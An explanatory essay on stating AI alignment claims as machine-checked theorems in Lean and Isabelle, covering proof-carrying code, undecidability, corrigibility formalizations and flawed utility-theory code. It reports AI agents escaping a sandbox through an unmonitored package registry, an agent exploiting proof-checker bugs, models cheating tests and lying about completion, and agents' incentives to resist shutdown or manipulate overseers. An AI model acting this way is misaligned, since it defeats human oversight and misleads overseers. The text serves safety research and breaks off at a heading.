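# Formalizing AI alignment claims as machine-checkable proofs

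## What a machine-checked proof is and why alignment researchers want one

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. People write and check these proofs with programs called proof assistants. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. Mathematicians use them for proofs that are too long or too intricate for ordinary peer review. Engineers use them to show that software behaves correctly on every possible input, which testing can rarely do.

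AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment researchers want to write safety properties as theorems, let anyone search for proofs, including AI systems, and use a proof assistant to check them. Nobody would then have to trust an AI to accept a proof it wrote. How useful this approach can be depends mostly on how much of alignment can be stated as theorems, and researchers disagree considerably about that.

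### Definitions, axioms and the kernel

A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms and definitions, and its proof is a series of steps that shows this, where each step applies a fixed rule. On paper, mathematicians leave out the steps they expect a colleague to fill in. A proof assistant needs every step, but it comes with programs called tactics that work out the routine ones.

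Lean checks proofs by checking types, a process programmers already know. A type is a label such as "whole number" or "list of names", and many programming languages reject a program that puts a name where a number belongs. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes to an MIT lecture, explains how Lean extends this idea to proofs. The claim "3 is odd" is a type, and proving it means building an object of that type, in this case the number 1 together with a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof, checks that the object has that type.

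Lean's main kernel runs to about 8,000 lines of code. The rest of Lean is much larger and can contain bugs without letting a false theorem through, because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel. A set of 2026 lecture notes, *Introduction to Lean*, gives this design its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. (Kernels can have bugs too, which is why people have written independent checkers for Lean.)

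The kernel accepts three axioms. Under the first, two propositions that imply each other are equal. Under the second, objects linked by an equivalence relation become equal in the quotient by that relation, which is how one can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third lets one pick an element from any non-empty type without specifying which. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, so a reader can see whether the author added another. It also shows whether the theorem depends on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

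Most people writing proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, rather than starting from the axioms. In March 2026, Mathlib held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. A proof takes much more work when Mathlib lacks the mathematics it depends on. Freer's slides for the MIT lecture describe a probability theorem whose proof took two and a half pages on paper but more than 43,000 lines in Lean, because the measure theory it relied on was missing.

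### Reading a theorem in Lean

Freer and Subramanian give a small example from access control. A policy is a list of decisions, each of them "allow" or "deny", and a single deny anywhere in the list should override every allow. With the variables renamed and the cases reordered, their example looks like this:

```lean
inductive Decision where
  | allow | deny

def authorize (policy : List Decision) : Decision :=
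  match policy with
  | []             => .deny
  | .allow :: rest => authorize rest
  | .deny :: _     => .deny

theorem one_deny_is_enough (front back : List Decision) :
    authorize (front ++ (.deny :: back)) = .deny := by
  induction front with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => cases x <;> simp [authorize, ih]
```

A person has to read everything down to `:= by`, and can skip everything after it.

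- `inductive Decision` creates a type with exactly two members, allow and deny.
- `def authorize` introduces a function that takes a list of decisions, `policy`, and returns one decision. The line `match policy with` opens its three cases. An empty list gives deny. If the list begins with allow, the function drops that entry and moves on to the remainder, `rest`. A list that begins with deny gives deny, whatever follows.
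- `one_deny_is_enough` is only a label. It adds nothing to the meaning, and a reader should give it no weight.
- `(front back : List Decision)` makes the claim general: it concerns any two lists, `front` and `back`.
- `authorize (front ++ (.deny :: back)) = .deny` is the claim. Join the two lists with a deny between them, and `authorize` returns deny.

The last three lines prove the claim by induction on `front`. If `front` is empty or begins with deny, the joined list begins with deny and the function returns deny at once. If `front` begins with allow, the function moves on to a shorter list, for which the claim already holds. Readers don't need to follow these steps, because the kernel has checked them.

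However, `authorize` never returns allow. When it reads an allow, it moves on to the rest of the list, and when the list runs out, it returns deny. The theorem is true and the kernel accepts it, but a system built on this function, which is a teaching example, would lock everybody out. Checking the proof could not have revealed this problem. Trying to prove a second theorem, "a list with a single allow in it gives allow", would have revealed it, because that statement is false for this definition and the proof would have failed.

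In this case, one needs to read only two short definitions and the statement. In serious work, the definitions depend on further definitions, some of them in libraries that other people wrote, and a careful reader has to read all of those too.

### Finding a proof and checking one

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the search for a proof as a search through strings of symbols. Even with only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strings of length 100, and almost none of them proves anything. To check a given string, a program only has to go through it once and test each step against the rules. For Metamath, another proof assistant, a 300-line Python program does this in time proportional to the length of the proof.

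Guessing a good halfway point replaces one search for a proof of length 100 with two searches for proofs of length 50, which cuts the number of candidates from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Much of a mathematician's skill lies in guessing such points. Checking a proof doesn't take this skill, but it can be slow, because some Lean tactics write very short proofs that require a long computation from the kernel.

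The author of a proof can therefore be a stranger, someone incompetent, or a machine that nobody understands. Even the people who formalize the proof need not understand all of it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his theorems, about which he still had small doubts. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, says in the talk *Lean* that the team verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding it".

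The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs under the heading "malicious". In its strictest procedure, meant for cases such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

### Research that people cannot judge

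Alignment may need machine-checked proofs because developers of the most advanced AI systems have proposed that AI do much of the research on aligning its successors. In the ambitious form of this plan, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of six to twelve months, which would leave people very little time to read it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, disputes this version of the plan. AI agents already do some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures on which benchmarks or automated audits can measure progress.

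*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that alignment research no benchmark can score could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even when the AI agents doing it are not trying to sabotage anything. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which gives the test away to the model under test. They produce more than reviewers can read carefully, and some of their arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow. Later experiments expose mistakes in most sciences, but a mistake in alignment research might not be exposed until a misaligned system is released.

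Bowkis and colleagues cite persuasive but false mathematical proofs from current models, along with figures reported by the companies that built them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks elicit a model's worst behavior, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary research, but they still make it hard to trust an AI's claim that a proof is complete.

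Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. With a machine-checked proof, a reviewer doesn't have to consider the process or the author's motives. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how much reading this saves. The proof is hundreds of pages long and most people couldn't audit it, but the statement is short. If both are in Lean, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses Fermat's claim. Miranda thinks this takes far less work than checking the proof, but warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

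Bowkis and colleagues class proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, one with a clear standard of success. They worry about "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about its successor, or how much confidence ten papers deserve when all ten may share an unnoticed assumption. A proof assistant can help with these judgements only if someone first turns them into theorems.

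### From packet filters to provably safe AI

The idea of accepting an untrusted author's work because it comes with a checkable proof is about thirty years old. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let an operating system run code from untrusted authors. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of the operating system, not the kernel of a proof assistant.) The operating system publishes a safety policy. The code's author sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof once before running the program. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic an application needs. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those built by rival methods because they needed no safety checks while running.

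Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out the theory. The recipient derives a logical formula from the code it receives. If the formula is true, the code obeys the recipient's policy. The sender must supply a proof of exactly that formula, so a dishonest sender can't pass the check by proving an easier theorem. Code that has been tampered with either fails the check or is still safe. The recipient has to trust only its own policy and a simple checker. The policies were modest, such as reading only from valid memory addresses and keeping data in the expected format. Finding the proofs was the hard part, and Necula doubted that his method of generating them would scale to programs of realistic size.

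Tegmark and Omohundro thought that AI would remove this obstacle. Under their plan, every powerful AI system would run as proof-carrying code on hardware that can run nothing else, and similar checks would guard drones and DNA synthesis machines. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would control the specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed code to be a neural network, because the internals of language models look too messy to verify. Other AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software.

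The subtitle of their paper calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The core of the argument is sound, since no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. But the paper postpones the question of how to specify a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" and addresses easier ones, such as keeping intruders without valid credentials out of a computer. Later proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, add an explicit mathematical model of the world in which the system acts.

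### Five links

A safety claim has to pass through five links before a proof assistant can support it.

1. **Informal claim.** Someone puts the claim in ordinary language: one deny is enough to refuse access.
2. **Formal statement.** Someone writes it in the language of a proof assistant, along with every definition it uses.
3. **Proof.** A person, a tactic or an AI system finds an argument for the formal statement.
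4. **Check.** The kernel accepts or rejects that argument.
5. **Application.** People rely on the theorem as a fact about a real system.

If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the informal claim, and in `authorize` the two did not match. Miranda is optimistic about translating informal claims into formal statements, and suspects that most of what people care about, including love, can be put into mathematics. He concedes that someone still has to understand the formal statement, its definitions and its assumptions.

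The kernel does not guarantee that the application is correct either. Amazon's theorems about its authorization language, Cedar, apply to a 1,700-line Lean model, while customers use 15,700 lines of code in Rust, an ordinary programming language. Amazon runs 100 million random tests a night to check that the model and the Rust code give the same answers. By Freer's count, the proofs found 4 bugs and the tests found 21.

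Even a proof about the program itself covers only the part that someone chose to verify. In March 2026, de Moura told an audience that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. In April, Bowne and Spindler (2026) reported in *Formally Verified Code*, a security podcast, that someone had then used Claude to test the program on generated inputs and found two bugs in 105 million runs, both in code outside the proof.

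## Which alignment claims can be stated as theorems

A claim can become a theorem only if every term in it has a mathematical definition. "This assistant does not deceive its users" would need definitions of the assistant, its users and deception, and researchers do not agree on what deception is.

Alignment claims fall into six groups, depending on what they are about.

| Subject of the claim | Example | What a formal statement needs | Do accepted definitions exist? |
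|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized agents | An agent with this utility function never pays to disable its off switch | Sets of actions and observations, probabilities, a utility function | Yes for maximizing expected utility, no for "manipulate" or "shut down" |
| Oversight procedures | An honest AI can win a debate against any dishonest one | The rules of the procedure, models of the judge and the AIs, limits on their computing power | Yes for the rules, but the judge is a simplified stand-in for a person |
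| Learning algorithms | With enough data, the error rate on new cases is below 1%, with 99% probability | A source of data, a class of models, a measure of error | Yes, from statistics, usually on the assumption that new cases resemble the training data |
| One trained network | No small change to this image changes the network's answer | The weights, the computer's arithmetic, a set of inputs, a condition on outputs | Yes for small changes to an input, no for "harmful answer" |
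| The surrounding software | No program in this sandbox can reach the internet | A model of how programs run, a list of channels, a definition of a violation | Yes for memory safety and access control, while "escape" needs a new definition for each system |
| Intentions and effects on people | The system does not deceive its users | Definitions of belief, intention and harm, and a model of the people | Several rival definitions |

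A network's weights are a list of numbers, so a formal statement can describe the network exactly, but nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful answers" as a condition on its outputs. An idealized agent's goals are given by a formula, but it's unclear whether any deployed system is such an agent. For example, the theorems about resisting shutdown concern idealized agents, while the claim "the system does not resist shutdown" is about a trained network, the software that runs it and the people who can shut it down.

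### One exploit or none

A single example can prove some claims, but no number of examples can prove others. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the difference with two events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking tasks escaped an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. In both cases, a statistical model proposed candidates (attack programs in July, proofs in October), and a mechanical check identified the ones that worked.

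Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, does something the specification forbids. A computer can always find out whether this is true by running P for s steps. There are then two claims one might want to make about P:

- P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s). For some input and some number of steps, there is a violation.
- P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s). For every input and every number of steps, there is none.

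Logicians call the existential form Σ₁ and the universal form Π₁. An exploit proves the existential claim, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. No single test can prove the universal claim, because each test covers only one input and one number of steps. The claim that a given sentence has a proof is also existential. Mathematicians and attackers therefore need to find only one object, while a defender has to rule out every case.

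Some claims mix the two forms. "The system eventually carries out every request" means that for every request there is some later step at which the system has finished it. No finite run can refute this, since the system might still finish later.

An AI's failure to find exploits in a program cannot replace a proof that the program is safe. Consider a procedure that has a model try a limited number of attacks on each program, then answers "unsafe" if one works and "safe" if they all fail. "Unsafe" is always correct, but Kang and Kim prove that "safe" is wrong for infinitely many programs, however good the model is.

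If a procedure for deciding whether programs are safe were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections for them would make it always right. It could then solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. To find out whether a program E stops, one could use the corrected procedure to check a second program that simulates E and then does something forbidden. The second program is unsafe exactly when E stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem for every program, so the original procedure must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

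This result means only that a search that finds no exploit does not prove safety. It doesn't identify the programs that the search gets wrong, and they may be ones that nobody would write. A better model still finds more exploits with the same budget, which is valuable.

Kang and Kim consider two ways around the problem. The first relies on the fact that real computers have finite memory. A machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could check them all, and strictly speaking Turing's theorem does not apply. In practice n is in the billions, so nobody could finish the check. The second is to run the program in a sandbox that blocks forbidden steps, so that nobody has to prove anything about the program itself. This works only if every route out passes through the sandbox's monitor. The July agents left through a package registry (a service for downloading software) that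 the monitor did not cover.

### Rice's theorem and programs built for proof

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute. Take any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. (The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.)

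*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. Suppose a verifier could determine whether any given AI was aligned. An adversary could then build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verifier classifies it as aligned, and behaves if the verifier classifies it as misaligned. The verifier would be wrong about this AI in either case.

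Melo and colleagues reply that engineers can build a particular program so that its safety is provable, and don't need to verify arbitrary programs. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step, and must never reach 7. The invariant is that the counter is even. It holds at the start because 0 is even, and every step preserves it because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reaches it, however long the program runs.

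For AI systems, Melo and colleagues suggest adding a filter. They assume a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the model's output, the filter replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. As long as the model always stops, the judge accepts the combined system's output on every input, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

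Undecidability does not make provably safe AI impossible, and citing Rice's theorem as if it did is a mistake. But the theorem about the filter is nearly trivial once the judge is given, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also overstate the importance of stopping. A network that always stops and takes inputs of L bits can be checked completely, given enough time, because it has only 2ᴸ possible inputs. If inputs can be any length, there are infinitely many to check, even if the program always stops.

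The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier preprint of the same work, that placing a model in a loop, as AI agents do, can undo the guarantee. The loop might never stop, and the judge has approved only the individual outputs, not their combined effect.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that people could design a provably safe AI but doubts that they will. Few developers design for safety from the start, and some hope to reach general AI through brain emulation or simulated evolution, which would produce a program they had not designed. Trained neural networks have much the same problem, because developers design the training process, not the resulting program.

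Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a check of one finite system covers only that system. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell in general whether the next version will still be safe. But this limit applies to arbitrary rewrites, and an engineer could allow only those that come with a safety proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the measures that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, which seems fair. However, the conclusion that such measures involve a sacrifice is much weaker than the claim that nobody can verify a general AI that changes itself.

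### Where the risk goes after a proof

Suppose someone has proved that a program is safe. Kang and Kim list four places where the remaining risk goes.

- The verifier might accept something that is not a proof. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three bugs of this kind, one of which an OpenAI agent had turned into two different "proofs" of a falsehood.
- The axioms might contradict each other. For a universal safety statement, this is the only way the axioms can mislead. If an exploit existed, running it would be a finite computation, so the axioms would also prove that the program was unsafe. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but all proofs in a theory share this one assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for a century.
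- The definitions, including that of Viol, might not mean what people had in mind.
- The model might not match the deployed system. Kang and Kim use the word "schema" for the part of a formal system that says which real channels and events the symbols stand for.

The schema failed in July because the sandbox tests treated the package registry only as a channel for fetching packages, while the agents could also make the real registry send requests. A proof about the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

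Kang and Kim think different proofs can share everything but the schema. This is reasonable for mathematics, where thousands of people use the same definitions, but less convincing for alignment, where each new claim tends to need a new specification that few people have tested.

### "The system does not resist shutdown"

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made one of the first attempts to formalize this claim. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Their agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. Such an agent has a reason to resist by default, since it can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

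1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts, sees whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and acts again. A simple design rewards the agent for pursuing its normal goal if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that this design fails when the shutdown reward is too low or too high.

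To see why, suppose the normal goal is worth 10 points, the programmers press the button half the time, and shutting down on command earns c points. An honest agent expects 5 + c/2. If the agent could stop the programmers from pressing the button by telling a lie that loses it 1 point, it would get 9, so it does better by lying whenever c is below 8. If c is above 10, the agent does better by making sure they press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The range of c in which the agent has no incentive to do either gets narrower as the penalty for lying shrinks.

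A more careful approach, utility indifference, adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button:

correction = E[normal utility | not pressed] − E[shutdown utility | pressed]

The agent now gains nothing by changing the chance that someone presses the button. But Soares and colleagues prove that it chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press it, so it will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. This violates condition 4.

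The agent can also gain by rigging the button, which breaks condition 3. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction then rewards the agent as if heads were certain, so it expects 10.

Formalizing the claim exposed precise flaws in two plausible designs but did not produce a safe agent. Soares and colleagues also admit that they had no adequate definition of shutting down. For example, it is unclear whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop all its machinery at once, even if that endangers people nearby.

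### A theorem about corrigible agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to satisfy all five conditions. In the simplest version, an assistant plays a single round with a human. It can act immediately, which disables the off switch, or switch itself off, or wait for approval. If it waits, the human answers "on" or "off". The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

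- U₁, deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move.
- U₂, switch access: a penalty for changing whether the switch is expected to work.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
- U₄, low impact: a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is.
- U₅, the task: usefulness to the human, between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, and α₁ must be greater than α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best strategy is always to wait. Replacing any other move with waiting adds 2α₁ through the deference part, while the other parts can lose at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, which is less than 2α₁. Similar swaps show that the best strategy never includes a lie or an avoidable impact.

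The theorem shows less than it seems to, because an agent that gets more reward for waiting than it could from any other action will obviously wait. The assistant obeys because the rules of the game make the answer "off" always shut it down.

The definition of a working switch has a worse problem. In Nayebi's model, the switch works in a given state if the assistant reaches a shutdown state by waiting and hearing "off". But a shutdown state is defined as any state the assistant reaches this way or by switching itself off. The switch therefore works in every state by definition, and U₂ is always zero. A proof assistant would accept these definitions, as Lean accepted `authorize`, but an attempt to prove "the switch is broken in some state" would fail.

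Truthfulness also leaves room for manipulation. An assistant that waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact low can still choose which truths to tell, and it chooses the ones that lead to the highest task utility. If the task utility is flawed, as Soares and colleagues assume it may be, the assistant has a reason to pick true statements that persuade the human not to press "off".

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, including an action worth −2. A perfectly corrigible assistant asks for approval, gets it and takes the harmful action.

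A second theorem covers many rounds and assistants that can create other agents. These agents inherit the five parts because the model requires it, which is how Nayebi meets condition 4. The assistant may also have learned the five parts imperfectly and may plan imperfectly. The theorem limits the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact in any of T rounds:

P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

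Here ε combines the learning and planning errors, C depends on the weights, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. Nayebi estimates that suitable weights may exist only when γ is below about 1/3, unless the designer also limits the size of rewards. Even at 1/3, the sum in brackets is 29,524 after ten rounds, so the errors must be very small for the bound to be useful.

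The same theorem also guarantees that the human benefits overall, but only if the assistant's usefulness in its worst safe round is at least B, the maximum possible. In that case, the guarantee allows no error. It is therefore very close to a vacuous theorem, one that is true only because its assumptions can never all hold.

Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified. In general they can't, for the reason that Turing's theorem gives: an agent could simulate a program and misbehave only if the program stops. (The paper assigns the universal form to the set of unsafe agents, although its own formula gives that form to the safe ones. Formalizing the proof would have caught this.)

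Nayebi claims that a fast randomized test can decide whether an agent's chance of misbehavior over a fixed number of steps is exactly zero. The test runs the agent many times, adds noise for privacy, and passes the agent if the estimated rate of misbehavior is below a quarter. An agent that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would probably pass, so the test does not establish that the chance is zero. Whether it is zero is decidable over a fixed number of steps when there are finitely many possible runs.

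The biggest gap is between the agent in the theorems and a trained AI system. The theorems assume that the learned utility is within a small error of the intended one on every possible history, and that no other strategy would do much better by the intended utility. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, and a system with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in the rare case where someone tries to shut it down. To conclude that a trained system does not resist shutdown, one would first have to prove that it meets these assumptions. Nayebi treats this as an ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization, and suggests measuring truthfulness with question sets such as TruthfulQA. But passing a finite set of tests would not prove a claim about every history.

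## Machine-checked decision theory and social choice

The theorems about corrigible agents assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. The usual argument for this assumption is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The theorem is natural to formalize because economists have long agreed on the definitions, and both Isabelle and Lean have versions of it.

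### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery gives a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. Write p ≿ q if the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, p ≻ q if it likes p strictly more, and p ~ q if it is indifferent. The mixture αp + (1−α)r plays lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
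- **Transitivity:** if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- **Independence:** p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r, for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if p ≿ q ≿ r, then αp + (1−α)r ~ q for some α from 0 to 1.

If the axioms hold, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x). The function is unique except for its scale and zero point.

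To see how the proof works, suppose the outcomes are winning, drawing and losing a game of chess, and the agent likes winning best and losing least. Continuity implies that the agent likes some gamble between winning and losing exactly as much as a draw. A win gets utility 1 and a loss gets 0, so if that gamble wins 40% of the time, a draw gets 0.4. Independence lets us replace the draw in any lottery with this gamble, which leaves only chances of winning and losing. The chance of winning then equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of winning.

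*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves the theorem in Isabelle, using almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas. The axioms above follow the definitions in Parsert's file *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, which also records which axioms each lemma needs. Many lemmas about mixtures don't need continuity.

Parsert and Kaliszyk proved both directions of the theorem. Preferences that satisfy the axioms have a utility function, and preferences that come from a utility function satisfy the axioms. The second direction is easier and gets less attention, but it is a useful test of the definitions because the proof would have failed if an axiom had been too strong.

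### An axiom that is too strong

Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean 4 version with a different continuity axiom. If p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, the axiom requires one mixture of p and r that is strictly better than q and another that is strictly worse, with p and r both having nonzero probability in each mixture.

Textbooks use this form of the axiom only when q lies strictly between p and r, but Li's version also covers the case where q equals p. In the chess example, let p and q both be a certain win and r a certain loss. The axiom then requires some gamble between winning and losing to be strictly better than a certain win, but independence implies that every such gamble is strictly worse.

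So the axioms, as printed, contradict each other for any agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy them, and for that agent the theorem is trivial, because assigning every outcome a utility of 0 represents its preferences.

Lean accepted the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axioms. Li's worked example didn't reveal the problem because its middle lottery is strictly between the other two. Trying to prove the converse, that preferences based on a utility function satisfy the axioms, would have revealed it, since continuity as stated fails for every utility function that isn't constant. Li reports checking the converse for all the axioms, but the printed theorem covers only independence. An easy fix is to require p ≻ q ≻ r and treat the cases where q ties with p or r separately.

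### The "alignment" listing

Li then applies the theorem to AI. The Lean code defines a structure called `AlignedAIPreferences`. A structure in Lean is a bundle of fields, and anyone who builds an object of that type has to supply all of them. Some fields hold data, such as a utility function, and others hold proofs that the data meet some condition. With the variables renamed, the field about catastrophes is:

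```lean
safetyConstraint : ∀ (gamble : Lottery X) (bad : X),
  isCatastrophic bad → gamble.val bad > 0 →
    ∃ other, pref other gamble
```

In words, if a lottery gives any catastrophic outcome a positive probability, there is some lottery that the AI likes at least as much. Li says this establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes".

It doesn't establish any bound, because Li assumes the condition as part of the definition of an aligned AI rather than proving it. The condition is also trivial. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so one can always choose `other` to be `gamble`, and even an AI that likes catastrophes best satisfies the condition.

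Requiring `other` to be strictly better would help less than one might expect. Suppose an AI assigns utility 100 to a flourishing world, 99 to a catastrophe and 0 to a dull but safe world. It strictly prefers a guaranteed flourishing world to any lottery that risks catastrophe, so it meets the stronger condition. But if it can't bring about the flourishing world, it will choose the catastrophe over the dull but safe world.

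To bound the probability of catastrophe that an AI will accept, a proof must assume numerical limits on the AI's utilities. For example, suppose every catastrophe has a utility of −999 or less, every other outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the AI always has at least one option with no risk of catastrophe. That option has an expected utility of at least 0. An option with probability ε of catastrophe has an expected utility of at most (1 − ε) − 999ε = 1 − 1000ε, so an AI that maximizes expected utility never accepts a risk above 1 in 1,000. Lean could easily check this proof, but showing that a real AI's utilities meet the assumptions would be hard.

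The field about deferring to people has p and q swapped. Li states the intended rule correctly in the text: if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to, the AI should like p at least as much as q. The code instead requires the AI to like p at least as much as q when people prefer q to everything they prefer p to. If people's preferences are consistent, this means that whenever they prefer one option to another, the AI must like the less preferred option at least as much. Combined with the faulty continuity axiom, this means an AI counts as aligned only if it is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes.

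Another listing concerns reward models, which learn from people's choices how good an output is. In the text, Li describes the listing as proving that, under certain conditions, a learned reward model has complete and transitive preferences. But the code only declares this as an axiom, as noted in an appendix.

The axiom is also false as printed. A reward model's preferences compare expected utilities by default, but a Lean user can override that default. One can define a model that ranks lottery p above a different lottery q and makes no other comparison. This model fits a dataset that contains only that pair, but its preferences aren't complete. The axiom therefore leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove any statement. The `#print axioms` command would at least show which theorems depend on the axiom.

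The paper also includes executable code meant to compute an investor's utilities. The sample investor answers "yes" to every comparison and is therefore indifferent between all stocks, and the function that should compute utilities returns 0 for every stock. However, a comment in the code lists the output for Apple as 0.85.

Li can reasonably claim to have checked that expected-utility preferences satisfy independence and to have proposed a definition of aligned preferences, but the printed code doesn't support any claim about the safety of an AI system.

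Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans*, are much more careful about what they assume. They study preferences over bundles of several goods, and when one can score a bundle by adding up a score for each good. Where they haven't proved a hard step, they make it a named assumption in the theorem's statement. Their audited theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but they warn that a theorem with a clean axiom report can still have assumptions, which a reader can find in its statement. Lean also helped them discover that one of their early conditions was too strong when they tried it on a simple example.

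The paper's main claim, that double cancellation doesn't follow from the other axioms, still looks doubtful. The paper presents a counterexample as satisfying those axioms but violating double cancellation. But the counterexample scores bundles by adding, and every preference of that kind satisfies double cancellation in its usual form. If u(a) + v(y) = u(b) + v(x) and u(b) + v(z) = u(c) + v(y), adding the equations gives u(a) + v(z) = u(c) + v(x), which is what the condition requires. The theorem checked in Lean appears, from its name and the description of its proof, to be that the counterexample lacks a certain dense grid of values, which is different from violating double cancellation.

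### Arrow's theorem

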